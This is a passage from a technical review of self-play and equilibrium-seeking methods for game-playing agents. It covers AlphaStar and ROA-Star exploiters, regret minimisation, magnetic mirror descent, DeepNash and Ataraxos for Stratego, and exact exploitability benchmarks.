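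### Did the exploiters run out of weaknesses to find?

In the full training run, the later main agents consistently beat the earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each agent won at least 70% of games against the next. About 200 involved only main agents, while around 3 million involved at least one exploiter. An ordinary sequence of improving agents can therefore look almost free of cycles even when the game has millions of them.

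The main agents also improved against 17 held-out agents that followed particular human strategies, including a Cannon Rush. But strong players beat the final version with that tactic. The average over 17 opponents may have hidden a poor result against the Cannon Rush agent, or a person may carry out the rush better than a program trained to follow its build order.

Main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the same decline would occur if the exploiters were getting worse at finding the remaining weaknesses.

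Huang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation when they built their own copy of AlphaStar, in which the exploiters also lost their advantage late in training. They suggest that an exploiter that starts from imitation and explores freely has too little chance of finding a counter to a strong agent. Their version, ROA-Star, keeps the original exploiters and adds others that each concentrate on one strategy at a time.

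Some of these new exploiters start from the main agent's latest parameters and practise a plan that already works well for it, which can expose errors in the details of play. Others start from the imitation policy and practise plans that the main agent carries out badly. Simply rewarding this second group for resembling the plan did not work, because an agent could build the plan's common units, skip the crucial ones and still score well. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded each correct step only up to the first mistake, and trained the agent towards the step it had missed.

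After ten days of training, they played the main agents against all the stored players from both leagues:

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The 1% result means that an almost perfect counter to the copy existed, even though the copy's own exploiters had been losing their advantage. The exploiters' decline was therefore poor evidence that the copy was safe. Each main agent had already practised against players from its own league, so only the other league's players were unfamiliar to it. The copy used much less computing power than DeepMind's original, with 2,400 simultaneous games per agent instead of 16,000, so the 1% result may not apply to the original.

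Even after 50 days of training, ROA-Star only finished level with two of the three professionals who studied it. In KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the exploiters got stuck although the weakness was still there. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar problem.

### Minimising regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation, from 2007, approaches an equilibrium without training any best responses. At each decision, the algorithm keeps a running total for every action, called its regret, of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action than by following its actual policies. Under a common rule, the player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 1 more and scissors 2 more, so the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

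Low regret leads to low exploitability by a short argument. Let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the players' average policies, $\bar u$ player 1's average reward, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ how much more per game each player would have earned with its best fixed policy. Then

$$\max_\sigma u_1(\sigma,\bar\pi_2)=\bar u+r_1,\qquad \max_\tau u_2(\tau,\bar\pi_1)=-\bar u+r_2.$$

Adding the two lines cancels $\bar u$, so the exploitability of the average policies is $(r_1+r_2)/2$. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero, so does exploitability. In a game with many decisions, the algorithm weights the regrets at each decision by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead there. Reducing the regret at each decision separately is then enough.

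This method became the standard way to compute poker strategies, usually in a simplified version of the game with fewer hands or bet sizes. The guarantee then covers only the simplified version. In Lisý and Bowling's tests, a bot that had looked safe lost heavily to bet sizes it had not prepared for.

Neural networks could avoid the simplification, but Rudolph and colleagues describe two obstacles. First, the most direct way to learn regrets from sampled games gives very noisy estimates, especially in long games. Second, the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, not to the network's final version, so a second network or saved copies of earlier networks must represent that average.

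### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Regularised methods aim to make the final policy itself safe. They penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy, such as one that chooses every action equally often. One such rule, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

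Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, $\rho$ is the reference policy, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term rewards good actions, the second pulls the policy towards the reference, and the third keeps the step small.

The disc game shows why this can stop a cycle. Self-play there moves an agent at right angles to the line from the centre, so with step size $\eta$ each step multiplies its squared distance from the centre by $1+\eta^2$. A pull of strength $\alpha$ towards the centre changes this factor to

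$$(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2,$$

which is below 1 whenever $\eta<2\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$. With $\eta$ and $\alpha$ both 0.1, an agent ends 100 steps at about 0.61 times its original distance from the centre. Without the pull, it ends at about 1.64 times that distance, if it has not reached the edge first.

In the disc game, the reference point is also the equilibrium. In most games the two differ, so a constant pull toward the reference point leaves the policy between them. The remedy is to weaken the pull over time, or to move the reference point to the policy that training has reached and start again.

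DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) uses the moving reference to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The game has about $10^{535}$ possible states. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, DeepNash won nearly every match against existing programs and ranked third among the expert human players on the Gravon website.

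*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, which weakens the pull and takes smaller steps as training goes on. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them. After self-play, a third learns to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program uses those estimates when it searches before each move. Training cost a few thousand dollars, so strong play in a game of this size no longer requires a very large budget.

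### An exact comparison

Rankings against people cannot show which method is least exploitable, so Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Four were versions of noughts and crosses or Hex (a game about connecting two sides of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves. The fifth was a bluffing game with dice. Each game had between 6 and 27 million situations that a player could tell apart.

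They tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, then retrained the best five settings with ten new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in all. Three of the algorithms were general-purpose policy gradient methods: PPO, a closely related method, and magnetic mirror descent. The others were deep-learning versions of fictitious play, policy-space response oracles, regret minimisation and the DeepNash method.

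The three policy gradient methods did best overall and were about equal. The DeepNash method and fictitious play matched them in a few cases but were usually more exploitable. Policy-space response oracles did poorly in most of the games, although some runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. The regret-based algorithm was not competitive in any of the games.

Rudolph and colleagues stress that naive self-play can still produce policies that are as exploitable as possible. Their successful versions included a bonus for randomness, stronger than is usual for single-agent tasks, and a limit on the size of each update. These have much the same effect as the last two terms of magnetic mirror descent, so PPO with the right settings is close to an equilibrium-seeking method.

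The limit on training steps may have hurt the population methods most. Each run had 10 million steps, so a method that trains 20 best responses for each of two players would have only 250,000 steps per response. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only one version of each approach, though some have dozens. Bighashdel and colleagues, however, found population methods more robust than standard multi-agent learning in their games, so the ranking depends on the games, the settings and the amount of training.

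The Generals.io agent, which trained without a pool of old opponents, is further evidence that a simple method can work well. However, Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. Averaging parameters may smooth out some of the same swings as averaging policies in fictitious play, but it doesn't have the same guarantee.

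### When a pool of old opponents doesn't help

Old opponents take training time away from current ones. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, measured the effect in a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. PPO agents trained for 320,000 games against one of three kinds of opponent: their current selves, saved copies of themselves, or a rule-based program called Smart. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test program, where an equal share of wins would be 25%:

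| Opponents in training | Wins against random play | Wins against a simple program | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart did worst even against Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps producing the same few situations, while a learner's current self is always about the right strength. Training against saved copies may waste time on mistakes the learner has already stopped making.

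The difference between the first two rows is small. With 1,000 games each, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 percentage points against Smart, and each result comes from one training run. Current self-play also came first with a second learning method, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The randomness bonus mattered more than the choice between current and saved opponents, as adding it raised the win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%.

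None of Patwa's test opponents searched for weaknesses. In AlphaStar's results, current self-play also had much higher ratings than fictitious play, but the results showed forgetting that the ratings did not capture. The Big 2 study is therefore good evidence that a pool can slow learning on a small budget, but provides little evidence about whether a pool makes the final policy safer.

### What safe play costs

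Even a perfect equilibrium policy wins less than it could against weak opponents, because it is not designed to exploit their mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* gives exact figures for Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Against an opponent that never bets and always folds, an equilibrium policy earns 0.144 chips a hand. The best response is to bet every time, which earns 1.

In Leduc poker, the study used eight deliberately flawed opponents in training and kept another twelve for testing. An equilibrium policy averaged 0.41 chips a hand against the first eight, and a perfect response to each opponent would have averaged 1.53. The trained agent averaged 1.10 when it could look back at earlier hands against the same opponent, and 0.54 when that history was hidden. It did about as well against the twelve new opponents, averaging 1.16 with the history and 0.52 without it.

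An agent can therefore learn to recognise and exploit weak play, even by a new opponent. It is much less clear whether the agent stays safe while doing so. The study tested this by playing the agent against a fixed equilibrium policy, and the agent lost only a little. This is weak evidence of safety, because in a game such as rock-paper-scissors every policy breaks even against the equilibrium, including always playing rock. A better test would train an opponent to play badly for a few hands, draw the agent into a risky response, and then switch tactics.

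### How hard has anyone attacked these agents?

The published evidence for AlphaStar and ROA-Star comes from league opponents and from people. Both had exploiters during training, and each of AlphaStar's had as much hardware as a main agent, but they restarted repeatedly. A main exploiter could train for at most 4 billion steps between restarts, which took a day or two at the speed Vinyals and colleagues report. A run of that length used between 0.2% and 0.4% of the whole league's computing. By comparison, the ring attack used 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The main agents also kept changing, whereas KataGo stayed fixed while its adversary learned.

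Later exploiters benefited indirectly from earlier ones, because the main agents had already learned to handle the tactics that the earlier ones had found. A new exploiter had to find a different tactic, but usually had no more time to do it. An equally demanding test of AlphaStar would be to freeze its final main agent and train one attacker against it for about 74 days on the hardware of a single league agent. Vinyals and colleagues do not report such a test.

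The rankings of DeepNash and the Generals.io agent come from ordinary play and put no upper limit on exploitability either. Rudolph and colleagues calculate exploitability exactly by finding the best possible opponent. This is a stricter test than any trained attack, but their largest game has only 27 million situations. In Go, KataGo's nine-round defence is the closest thing to a league that has faced a determined attacker, and it still lost many games to a new ring attack even when it searched deeply.
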